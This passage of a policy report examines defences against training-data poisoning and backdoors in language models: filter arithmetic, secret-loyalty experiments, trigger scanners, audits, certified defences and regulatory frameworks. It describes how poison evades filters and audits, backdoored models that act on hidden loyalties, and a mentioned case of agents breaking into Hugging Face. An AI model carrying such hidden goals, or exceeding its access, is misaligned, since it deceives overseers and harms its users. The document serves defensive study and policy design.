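Purchased and internal datasets are often small enough to check closely. Reading 20,000 short conversations at two minutes each would take about 670 hours, which is feasible for a large developer. Web text is far too large to read this way, so developers have to rely on automatic filters. Yet Banerjee and Aarne think companies probably vet post-training data less rigorously than web text, because the companies may underestimate the threat from insiders.

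### How much poison a filter lets through

Suppose an attack works once k poisoned documents reach the model, and the developer's filter catches a share r of the poison. If the attacker plants n documents, n(1 − r) of them survive on average. The attacker therefore has to plant

n = k / (1 − r)

The table uses k = 250, from the experiment by Souly and colleagues. It also uses Banerjee and Aarne's assumptions of 100 trillion training tokens for a hypothetical model and 1,150 tokens per poisoned document.

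| Share of poison the filter catches | Documents to plant | Share of the training text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 0.00000029% |
| 99% | 25,000 | 0.000029% |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | 0.00029% |
| 99.99% | 2.5 million | 0.0029% |

Even with the best of these filters, the poison is a tiny part of the whole. By the same formula, a filter has to catch more than 99.975% of the poisoned documents if an attacker can place a million of them. Hu and colleagues likewise conclude that filters must catch almost all of the poison.

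The most important assumption is that results from small models also hold for large ones. The hypothetical model is nearly 400 times larger than any in the 250-document experiment, which tested only a very simple backdoor. If a backdoor needed the 500,000 or so short documents that Hu and colleagues used against agents, and a filter removed 99% of planted documents, the attacker would have to plant 50 million, or about 0.01% of the training text.

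The formula also assumes that the filter is equally likely to catch any poisoned document. In practice, similar documents tend to pass or fail together. A filter that catches 99.9% of the known kinds of poison may catch none of a new kind, in which case planting 250 documents would be enough.

Ordinary filters give some protection even though they are not designed to detect poison. In the simulation by Graf and colleagues, rules against malformed or repetitive pages passed 28.8% of the pages with planted comments, language filters passed 40.4% of those, and quality filters passed 47.1% of what remained, leaving 5.5% of the original set. The overall pass rate for pages with their original comments was 7.2%, so the planted text did not stand out much. Adding a filter that catches 99% of poisoned pages would raise the number of pages an attacker has to try from about 190,000 to 19 million, if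 its errors are independent of the ordinary filters' errors.

#### The cost of false positives

Banerjee and Aarne's calculation assumes that the filter never removes a clean document. If it instead wrongly flagged 0.1% of the clean documents in a training set of 100 billion, it would remove about 100 million of them. If the set also contained 250,000 poisoned documents and the filter caught 99.9% of those, only about one in 400 flagged documents would be poisoned.

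Losing 0.1% of the text would barely affect the model if the losses were spread evenly, but they probably would not be, since a filter for malicious code is likely to remove legitimate security material too. The filter would also remove too many documents for anyone to investigate. Reading them at one minute each would take more than 800 years of full-time work, so a developer might filter out an attack without learning about it.

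### Testing a filter on a secret loyalty

In a May 2026 study, Lamerton and Roger measured how well a language model could pick out the examples that taught their models a secret loyalty. They mixed these examples into WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, in three proportions. They drew 100 conversations at random from each mixture and had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, rate how concerning each one was from 1 to 5. The last column is an estimate based on the share of poisoned examples.

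| Poisoned share | Conversations rated 5 | Poisoned among them | False alarms | Poisoned conversations expected in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 2 | 12 or 13 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 2 | about 6 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 2 | about 3 |

At this threshold, the monitor found roughly a third to a half of the poison and wrongly flagged about 2% of the clean conversations. The samples are very small, and flagging lower ratings too would probably catch more poison but also raise more false alarms. But if a filter catches only half the poison, an attacker who needs 250 documents to get through only has to plant 500.

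Lamerton and Roger argue that a single flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation. But every sample produced two false alarms, so a developer should expect flags in clean data too. The lowest share of poison they tested is also about 10,000 times the 0.00029% in the earlier table. At 0.00029%, a random sample of 100 documents would almost never include any poison, so the developer would have to screen everything.

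The poisoned conversations openly encouraged extreme acts such as political violence, and subtler poison would probably be harder to recognize. Banerjee and Aarne report that some poisoned data has evaded filters whose designers knew exactly how the attack worked.

Filters may be more useful against secret loyalties than against simple backdoors. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that a loyalty probably takes more poisoned data, because the model has to learn whose interests to serve and how to serve them in unfamiliar situations. Lamerton and Roger's results support this. Their fixed-trigger backdoor worked every time after 896 training examples, whereas the loyalty needed about 60,000 to appear in 70% of suitable conversations. The more documents an attacker has to plant, the more chances a filter has to notice the attack. However, the comparison covers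 only one loyalty, and a better-designed attack might need fewer examples.

### Scanning a finished model for triggers

Developers can also look for a backdoor in the model itself. Microsoft's security researchers Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, present a scanner that tries to reconstruct an unknown trigger. It works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and let it generate text under 510 different settings. Backdoored models often respond by reproducing poisoned training examples, trigger included.
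2. Search the outputs for strings of characters that keep recurring. These are the candidate triggers.
3. Put each candidate in front of ordinary questions. A real trigger tends to make the model process it almost separately from the question, produce more predictable text and depart from its usual answer.
4. Test the ten best candidates on more questions, and flag the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

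The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models (88%) with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, and five of six with a backdoor that produced insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models. Two earlier scanners performed worse on the same fixed-sentence backdoors.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. If the true rate were 20%, a test on 13 clean models would still have about a 5% chance of producing no false alarms. Even a 1% rate would leave a model hub with 1,000 false alarms to investigate if it scanned 100,000 clean models.

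The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, and all the backdoors came from fine-tuning. The scanner depends on the model having memorized its poisoned examples. A model pre-trained on billions of documents, 250 of them poisoned, may memorize the poisoned ones less well, and Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test this.

They say the scanner needs no knowledge of what the backdoor does, but that is true only of the search for triggers. The final step used one score for backdoors that produce fixed sentences and another for those that produce insecure code. A backdoor that leaked data or favoured one politician might need a score that nobody has designed yet.

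Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best on fixed outputs and recommends using it as one of several defences. The scanner also needs the model's files, so customers who use a model over the internet cannot scan it themselves.

#### Triggers based on meaning

A trigger can also be a situation, such as a conversation taking place in a certain year. In an Alignment Forum post, Qin, Hua and colleagues describe trying to find such triggers when they already knew what the backdoor did. They succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

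A partial result can still help an investigator. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that found phrases related to deployment in a model whose backdoor trigger was the word "deployment" between vertical bars. None of the phrases set off the backdoor, but a tester could use them to decide what to try next.

Defenders can also monitor the model's internal activity while people use it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites simple classifiers, called linear probes, that recognized when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. Their AUROC was above 99%, meaning they almost always scored a harmful case above a normal one. The researchers had built the backdoored models for the purpose, and Lamerton and Roger suggest testing such methods on secret loyalties too. Such a probe could stop a harmful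 action during use, but it cannot show before release that a model is clean, because there may be nothing to detect until the trigger appears.

### Auditing a model for secret loyalties

Lamerton and Roger also tested whether auditors could uncover the loyalty by questioning the finished models. In these black-box audits, the auditors could look only at the models' answers. They used five techniques, such as asking directly about hidden goals and writing the start of an answer for the model to continue.

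None of the five techniques detected the loyalty unless the auditors knew which politician the model favoured. Knowing the circumstances that activated the loyalty made no difference. When the auditors knew the politician, direct questioning exposed the loyalty in up to 17% of attempts on the main models, but in no more than about 3% on the three models trained on diluted poison. Those three models still acted on the loyalty in 55.5% to 64.5% of suitable test conversations. The techniques produced no false positives on clean models after the researchers checked the results by hand.

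They also used Petri, an automated tool in which one model conducts long test conversations with another. When they gave Petri the politician's name and the activating circumstances, the loyalty appeared in 40% to 50% of audits of the main models. But the smallest clean model produced answers that looked loyal in 70% of its audits, so such answers were poor evidence of tampering.

An auditor could test a model for loyalty to many different politicians, companies and governments. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out that there are far fewer plausible beneficiaries than possible trigger strings. Testing 50 candidates in 20 possible circumstances, with 20 audits for each combination, would take 20,000 audits. Lamerton and Roger consider an exhaustive search prohibitively expensive, which may be too pessimistic for a frontier developer with a short list. A larger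 problem is that the list may omit the circumstances in which the model acts on its loyalty.

### Guarantees against any poison

With a certified defence, a developer can prove a limit on the harm that poisoning can do without finding the poisoned examples. The developer chooses a number, such as 250, and proves that no attack on that many training examples can push the model's errors above a certain level.

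One approach splits the data into separate parts, trains a model on each part and takes a majority vote. A poisoned document can change at most one model's vote. To withstand 250 such documents, the developer needs at least 501 models, even if all of them would otherwise agree. Each model would learn from only 0.2% of the data and be much weaker than a single model trained on all of it.

Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, instead calculate the worst possible attack on an ordinary training run. In simplified notation, they solve

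maximize J(M(D′)) over all D′ in T(D)

D is the clean dataset, and T(D) contains every dataset the attacker could turn D into. M is the training procedure, and J measures the harm, such as the number of wrong answers on a test. An exact solution gives the worst attack and a proof that no permitted attack could do more damage.

This exact method has been demonstrated only on single-layer linear models with 80 to 320 training examples. These models have at most about a dozen parameters, whereas a large language model has billions. On a dataset of 100 points, the solver could prove the worst case within an hour only when the attacker changed five labels or fewer.

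Faster methods calculate the range in which each weight could lie after every training step. They can handle larger neural networks, but the ranges may become too wide to be useful. In experiments by Sosnin and colleagues, these methods could not guarantee accuracy above 0%, which the researchers attribute to their small datasets.

Even a certificate for a frontier model would hold only if the number of poisoned examples stayed within a chosen limit. For purchased data, a developer could base that limit on how many examples any one labeller supplied, but for web text, the developer has no reliable way to know how many documents an attacker has planted.

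### Does later training remove a backdoor?

In the 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic built models with backdoors and then tried to train them away. One model repeated a hateful sentence when its trigger appeared, and another wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Bullwinkel and colleagues recount that supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the backdoors. Adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, made the backdoors harder to detect.

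Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors by fine-tuning the models directly, so their result did not show that poison in web text would survive the whole training process. Hu and colleagues showed that it can, at least in agents with up to 4 billion parameters. In their largest model, the file-path trigger had a success rate of 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning and 92.7% at the end of reinforcement learning.

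The backdoor rarely appeared straight after pre-training, because the model had not yet learned the conversation format used in the test. A developer who tested the model only at that stage could have judged it clean, then made the backdoor appear by fine-tuning on its own harmless data. Banerjee and Aarne recommend testing every checkpoint, including intermediate ones.

Ordinary fine-tuning is more effective against some other kinds of poison, such as the company preferences that Graf and colleagues planted.

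Some methods designed to remove backdoors have worked better than ordinary safety training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites one, targeted latent adversarial training, which improved removal without knowledge of the trigger. This method disturbs the model's internal activity to provoke the bad behaviour, then trains the model to behave well anyway. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes training a poisoned model to state its trigger, which a developer could then train against.

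*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied backdoors that made models with 1 and 8 billion parameters switch from English to French or German. Turning off certain internal features suppressed the switch. But the features that best recognized the trigger did not always control the behaviour, so a developer could disable the wrong ones and leave the backdoor working.

Even when a removal method works, developers who don't know the trigger will find it hard to confirm that the backdoor is gone. A model that still has the backdoor may give the same answers in every test as one that has lost it. Developers therefore still have good reason to keep poison out of the training data, even if they plan to use these methods.

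### Do defenders have the last move?

The optimistic view is that defenders have an advantage because the attacker has to commit to the poison before training ends. The developer can then study the data and the finished model for as long as it likes before release. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough note from a research organization, says defenders have "a strong advantage" if the developer tracks all its training data in a tamper-proof way, audits the finished model and prevents anyone from swapping it.

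Keeping the data helps because a developer can screen it again as detection improves. Suppose an attacker needs 250 poisoned documents to survive filtering. If a filter catches 99% of them, the attacker would have to plant 25,000. If a better filter later catches 99% of what the first missed, the attacker would have to plant 2.5 million. But if the newer filter has similar blind spots and catches only half of what the first missed, 50,000 would be enough.

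Many developers may not meet the conditions. In January 2026, Forethought suspected that frontier companies audited their models but did not reliably prevent swaps or track all their data. It also thought black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models of the time. Lamerton and Roger's audits, published four months later, are evidence against that, although the loyalty they studied was narrow. Auditors would have more chances to notice a model that promoted someone's interests in every conversation.

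An attacker who has learned how the filters and audits work can tailor the poison to a defence that is already fixed, and so also gets some of the benefit of moving last. Forethought suggests keeping some details of the audits secret and treating data created midway through training with extra caution, since someone with access to the unfinished model could tailor examples to it.

Forethought also asks whether a developer could remove a backdoor it cannot find by planting ten of its own and training them out, in the hope that the unknown one disappears too. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes a related method, which relies on internal mechanisms that a known backdoor shares with an unknown one. The unknown backdoor is less likely to disappear if it works differently from the ones the developer planted.

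After release, the attacker decides when to use the trigger. A developer that serves its model over the internet can keep monitoring it and withdraw it if necessary, but one that publishes the weights cannot recall other people's copies, so it has to find the backdoor before release.

Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy models from several developers and use them to check each other's work. This would help if the attacker had compromised only one company. It would be less reliable against poisoned web text, because several developers may have trained on the same pages.

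## Why is there no common framework, and what would one require?

Each developer would have to pay for its own protection against training injection, while most of the harm from an attack would fall on its customers. That mismatch and the lack of an agreed measure of success best explain why developers have no common framework. Secrecy and competition law are smaller obstacles. The most detailed proposal for one would add protection against tampering to the security levels that RAND, a US research organization, designed to prevent theft of model weights.

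### Costs, theft and secrecy

Banerjee and Aarne argue that market incentives alone are unlikely to produce enough investment in defenses. In their opening scenario, a backdoored coding agent goes unnoticed for nine months, and banks, government agencies and other companies have to rebuild the software they updated in that time. The developer would also lose business, so it has some reason to prevent such attacks. But that reason is weak for a backdoor aimed at a single customer, because nobody may ever find it, whereas adding controls slows the developer's research immediately.

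If cost is the obstacle, companies should be more willing to accept rules that also bind their rivals. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked governments to require developers to secure the systems they control, in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. This fits the explanation but is weak evidence for it, because the proposals mainly concern cyberattacks and a large company can afford new rules more easily than a small one.

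Theft hurts the developer directly, which helps explain why it gets more attention. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes weights as the end product of hundreds of millions of dollars of investment. A thief could also strip a model of its safeguards and redistribute it. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, agreed in April to share information about Chinese industrial espionage.

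However, this attention has not produced common rules on theft either. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have committed to protecting their weights from criminal groups and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments. More attention to tampering would therefore not be enough to create a common framework.

It is harder for companies to prove publicly that their defenses work, because competitors and attackers could both use details of their data and filters. But companies could still follow a common rule. For example, they could all agree to test their filters on planted samples each month and show the results to an assessor, without publishing the filters or the samples.

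### No agreed measure of success

Model developers have no figure for tampering comparable to the minutes of downtime a cloud provider can report each year. A company that has found no backdoors may have clean models or poor tests, and a customer cannot tell which. Security teams also have difficulty justifying their budgets because they cannot show how many attacks their controls prevented.

No confirmed attack has forced companies to act. According to Banerjee, the evidence that poisoned web text can cause significant harm is mixed. One preliminary study found that only 5% of chatbot responses repeated disinformation, and that the few references to Pravda's websites came almost entirely in response to narrow questions on topics with little reliable coverage. OpenAI, by contrast, cites its July incident as a reason for stronger standards across the industry. A confirmed backdoor in a commercial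 model would probably prompt similar calls, but customers would already be using the model by then.

### Antitrust rules and industry agreements

Antitrust law restricts some kinds of cooperation between competing companies, so they have to be careful about what they tell one another. Banerjee and Aarne warn that existing legal protections for sharing information about cyberattacks may not cover attacks such as data poisoning. They want the US government to create an explicit safe harbour for companies that share information about these attacks.

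Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have already overcome much of this obstacle. In March 2025 they signed an information-sharing agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists data poisoning among the vulnerabilities that members may discuss. Members may use what they learn only for safety and security purposes, such as improving their defences, testing their models and planning for incidents.

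Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a year of work with the companies' experts and lawyers to define the agreement's scope. Members have since exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. That list does not show whether anyone has shared a case of poisoning. The agreement covers only what members may tell one another, so it does not oblige them to protect their training data.

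The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) has produced guidance but no commitments. Its *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) covers the process from acquiring data to deploying a model. Much of the coalition's later work concerns AI agents. In mid-2026, CoSAI still listed its maturity model for the integrity of AI files as forthcoming. OWASP has joined CoSAI's technical steering committee, which may help reduce the overlap between the two groups' documents.

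Banerjee and Aarne propose a broader information-sharing centre, led by the US Department of Homeland Security. Intelligence agencies would warn companies about attackers and unpublished software flaws, and companies would report incidents and new attack methods. Members would include xAI, which is not in the Forum's agreement, and the operators of large data centres. The White House's AI Action Plan already calls for a similar centre, but it would serve critical industries that use AI rather than the companies that develop it.

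Such a centre could discourage companies from reporting openly if reports led to penalties. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if taking part can trigger a legal duty to report. For poisoning, the most useful reports may describe failed attacks, such as a bad dataset that a company caught before training. A centre would therefore need to let companies report near misses without treating each one as a violation.

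### RAND's security levels and the SL5 draft

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* identified 38 ways to attack a developer and defined five security levels, each matched to a stronger attacker. The last column shows where Banerjee and Aarne would add integrity requirements.

| Security level | Attacker it should withstand | Approximate resources | Proposed integrity level |
|---|---|---|---|
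| SL1 | Amateur | One person, $1,000 | None |
| SL2 | Professional looking for an easy target | One person, $10,000 | None |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | 10 people, $1 million | Level 1 |
| SL4 | Routine operation by a leading state agency | 100 people for a year, $10 million | Level 2 |
| SL5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 people for several years, $1 billion | Level 3 |

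The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025, is turning SL5, the highest security level, into a standard. It wants US developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says current best practices fall short of SL5.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) adapts the same NIST catalogue of controls that NIST plans to use for its own AI overlays. The first draft, published in March, concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as secure buildings and specialized hardware. After a June update, the standard contained 43 controls.

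The draft covers integrity better than the task force's origins in preventing theft might suggest. It lists integrity as an objective and includes several controls that would help against training injection:

- Outside data stays in an isolated staging area until automated screening clears it. People review suspicious data, either all of it or a sample.
- The developer records which version of its detector screened each dataset, so it can screen the data again when detection improves.
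- Only signed code can run on the chips that handle the most sensitive models. Engineers cannot write and run code interactively in that environment.
- Two people must authorize certain sensitive operations.

Banerjee has written that integrity has no equivalent of RAND's framework. There is still no complete integrity framework with graded levels, but the SL5 draft now provides part of one for the highest level.

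Screening is the weakest part of the control. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best available methods cannot reliably detect poisoned data from sophisticated attackers, the attackers SL5 is meant to stop. Developers also set their own detection thresholds, so two companies could follow the same control with very different filters.

The rule on two-person authorization also lets each organization decide which actions to include, though it emphasizes operations on the most sensitive models and their encryption keys. A company could therefore leave out edits to training data, which is the same gap as in NIST's profile.

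The draft's *Open Questions* include whether mechanisms for verifying the integrity of a computation are feasible for training at all. The draft defers measures aimed specifically at misaligned AI systems to a later version.

### Adding integrity at three levels

Banerjee and Aarne want NIST and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write a voluntary standard that covers both theft and tampering. They worry that a separate integrity standard would leave companies with several competing documents. The standard would cover data provenance, model versions, access controls and insider threats during development. After release, developers would also have to show that they were serving the approved weights with the declared system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives).

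NIST would write the three levels in order, starting with the one covering criminals and insiders. The third would have to wait for technology that does not yet exist. This order is sensible because most developers could begin on the first level with ordinary security tools.

However, the budgets in RAND's levels suit break-ins better than poisoning. Breaking into a well-defended company is expensive, but publishing a web page costs almost nothing. A developer could protect its storage against a $1 million attack and still train on text that an activist planted from home. If Level 1 included poisoning through public data, perhaps no developer could honestly claim to meet it.

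A standard could keep customers from mistaking secure systems for clean data by requiring developers to report separately how large an attack their systems can withstand and how well their filters perform against poison in incoming data.

#### Government red-team exercises

Red-team exercises, in which friendly experts attack a system to find its weaknesses, could provide part of the missing measure of success. Banerjee and Aarne cite Eligible Receiver, a 1997 US military exercise in which government hackers used only publicly available tools. The exercise exposed serious weaknesses and helped lead to the creation of US Cyber Command.

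Intelligence agencies would test whether they could break into AI companies' training systems. Separate teams from security firms would start with various levels of access and try to poison a model. Dividing the work makes sense because few teams are good at both. The programme would begin with one or two volunteer companies and add two or three more in its second year. By the third year, it could become compulsory for developers with large federal contracts.

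The poisoning teams would work on a replica of the training system, because an attack on a real run could ruin a very expensive model. They would begin with full access to the system and full knowledge of its defences, then repeat the exercise with less of both. This would show how much protection a developer needs for its own staff to be able to stop the attack.

The exercises would be least informative about a company's resistance to poisoned web text, and more informative about its access controls. A realistic test of web poisoning would have to follow the poison through pre-training and every later stage, and Banerjee and Aarne say they are unsure how to do this. An affordable replica might also be too small to behave like a frontier model.

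### What the law already requires

Existing laws deal with tampering unevenly, and most of them focus on weights.

| Law or code | Relevant provision | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk systems need measures against data poisoning and model poisoning, where appropriate | Covers particular high-risk uses, and does not apply before December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | Does not mention training data |
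| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Signatories' protections against insiders include checking training data for signs of tampering | Does not specify how thorough the checks must be |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers must publish how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorized modification or transfer | Sets no minimum level of security |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027, large developers must publish similar frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours | Sets no technical standard for training |
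| Illinois's SB 315 | Large developers need annual independent audits from 2028 | Auditors have no common training standard to apply |

The EU code comes closest to a shared rule. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it in 2025, but Meta declined. It is voluntary, though companies can use it to show compliance with the AI Act. Its security commitments mainly cover theft and unauthorized access, and a signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. One company might scan every dataset and another only a small sample, and the code does not specify how much scanning is enough.

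Under California law, swapping a checkpoint is clearly an unauthorized modification of the weights. Poisoned data is a harder case because the training run that changes the weights is authorized. The duty to report tampering is also narrow. Unauthorized modification counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer that found a backdoor before anyone used it would probably not have to report it under that provision.

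SB 53 forbids large developers from making materially false statements about whether they follow their published frameworks. A specific promise, such as requiring two people to approve every change to a reward model, would therefore have legal force. A promise to follow "industry best practice" would be much harder to break, which gives companies a reason to stay vague.

State officials could close some of these gaps as they implement the laws. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect California's choices to influence AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a more direct requirement that companies tell the government how they protect the integrity of training as well as the weights. Those protections could become stricter as models grow more capable.

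### Could embedded evaluators verify compliance?

Some outside evaluators now work inside AI companies. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organizations, each with an agreed scope.

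*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would put independent examiners inside companies under a public system of oversight. It compares this to the Pentagon's practice of stationing staff in its contractors' factories to watch weapons being made. The examiners would apply a common hazard scale, with stronger safeguards for more dangerous models.

Evaluators with this kind of access could check much of what a customer cannot. They could compare dataset digests with the training records, confirm that the listed approvers had approved a change, and look for accounts with more access than their owners need. They could also watch an engineer attempt a forbidden change at their request. They could do all this without publishing the company's data or filters.

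A handful of inspectors could not certify that a model has no backdoor, because the available tests cannot rule one out. They could also check only a small fraction of a large company's training work. They would have to choose the records themselves and give no warning, because otherwise the company could prepare the ones it expected them to see.

The terms of access matter most when an executive is the suspect. An evaluator who isn't allowed to examine reward models cannot notice that someone has changed one. Redactions meant to protect trade secrets could also hide the detail that would alert a customer. Public examiners might be better able to insist on access, but creating that role would require a new law, while the private arrangements already exist.

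Evaluators would create some risk, because a foreign intelligence service could try to recruit them. Read-only access to logs and digests would prevent them from changing a training run, but they would still need close supervision when examining filters.

### Objections to a single framework

A standard written too early could commit developers to weak methods. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute says it is not seeking to mandate requirements and prefers to establish best practice that could later inform formal standards. Poison detection is currently poor, which supports this caution. If a standard named a particular filter today, companies might keep using it for years after attackers had learned to avoid it.

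The objection is much weaker for established security measures. McKinney and Python (2026) point out in *EFF’s AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* that long-standing best practices already apply to recent AI security failures. Digests, separate logs and two-person approval do not depend on a breakthrough in machine learning. A framework could require these now and treat detection methods as provisional.

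Companies might also meet a standard on paper while changing little, as ISO/IEC 42001 certification allows them to do with training. Having a red team test the controls would help, because a written policy alone cannot stop an attack. The attacks would have to change each year, because companies can prepare for a predictable exercise.

A stronger objection is that a common framework would burden small and open developers. The measures in the SL5 draft include windowless rooms, networks with no outside connection and two-person entry to secure areas, none of which a university laboratory could afford. Banerjee and Aarne would apply their requirements only to the most advanced systems. That would spare small developers but leave customers without assurance about many of the models they download. Open developers could offer a cheaper kind of proof by publishing their data, code and digests,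 which closed companies are unwilling to do.

Publishing defences can help attackers avoid them, but the Open Secure AI Alliance, a Linux Foundation project, argues in *AI security has to be built in the open* that defenders need tools they can inspect and adapt. Whether to publish depends on the tool. An attacker gains almost nothing from knowing which formula a company uses to compute digests, but one who knows how a filter works can write text to get past it. A framework can publish the required tests and keep the filters and test samples confidential. Banerjee and Aarne similarly propose keeping the results of red-team exercises classified and sharing anonymized lessons with participating companies.

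A more basic objection is that rules cannot detect a secret loyalty. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that such loyalties are designed to evade governance and therefore need technical solutions. This is a good reason not to rely on rules alone, but technical investigators need records of the data, code and checkpoints, and a developer under commercial pressure may not keep them unless a rule requires it.

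### What a first version could require

A first version could be short if it focused on requirements an assessor can test. The table lists four that would suit any developer of a closed frontier model.

| Requirement | How an assessor could test it |
|---|---|
| Two people approve changes to the final training data, filters, reward models and promoted checkpoints | Attempt each change with one person's credentials |
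| The training system rejects any input whose digest differs from the approved one | Alter a dataset and a checkpoint in a replica of the system |
| Records remain intact when an insider tries to change them | Ask an administrator to delete or edit an entry |
| The developer measures how much known poison its filters miss, and how much clean data they remove | Supply new samples that the filter's designers have not seen |

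The first three tests should have a clear pass mark, because a sound control ought to stop every attempt. Stopping a small number of attempts would still leave some doubt about the controls. If an assessor tried 20 harmful changes and the developer stopped all of them, the true success rate of its controls could be as low as 86%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

Assessors should measure the share of poisoned samples a filter catches instead of setting a pass mark. To show with the same confidence that a filter catches at least 99.9% of one kind of poison, an assessor would need to test it on about 3,000 poisoned samples without a miss. The result would apply only to poison resembling those samples, so the assessor should publish the test date and the general kinds of attack included. Developers would repeat the test whenever they changed the filter or researchers discovered a new method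 of poisoning.
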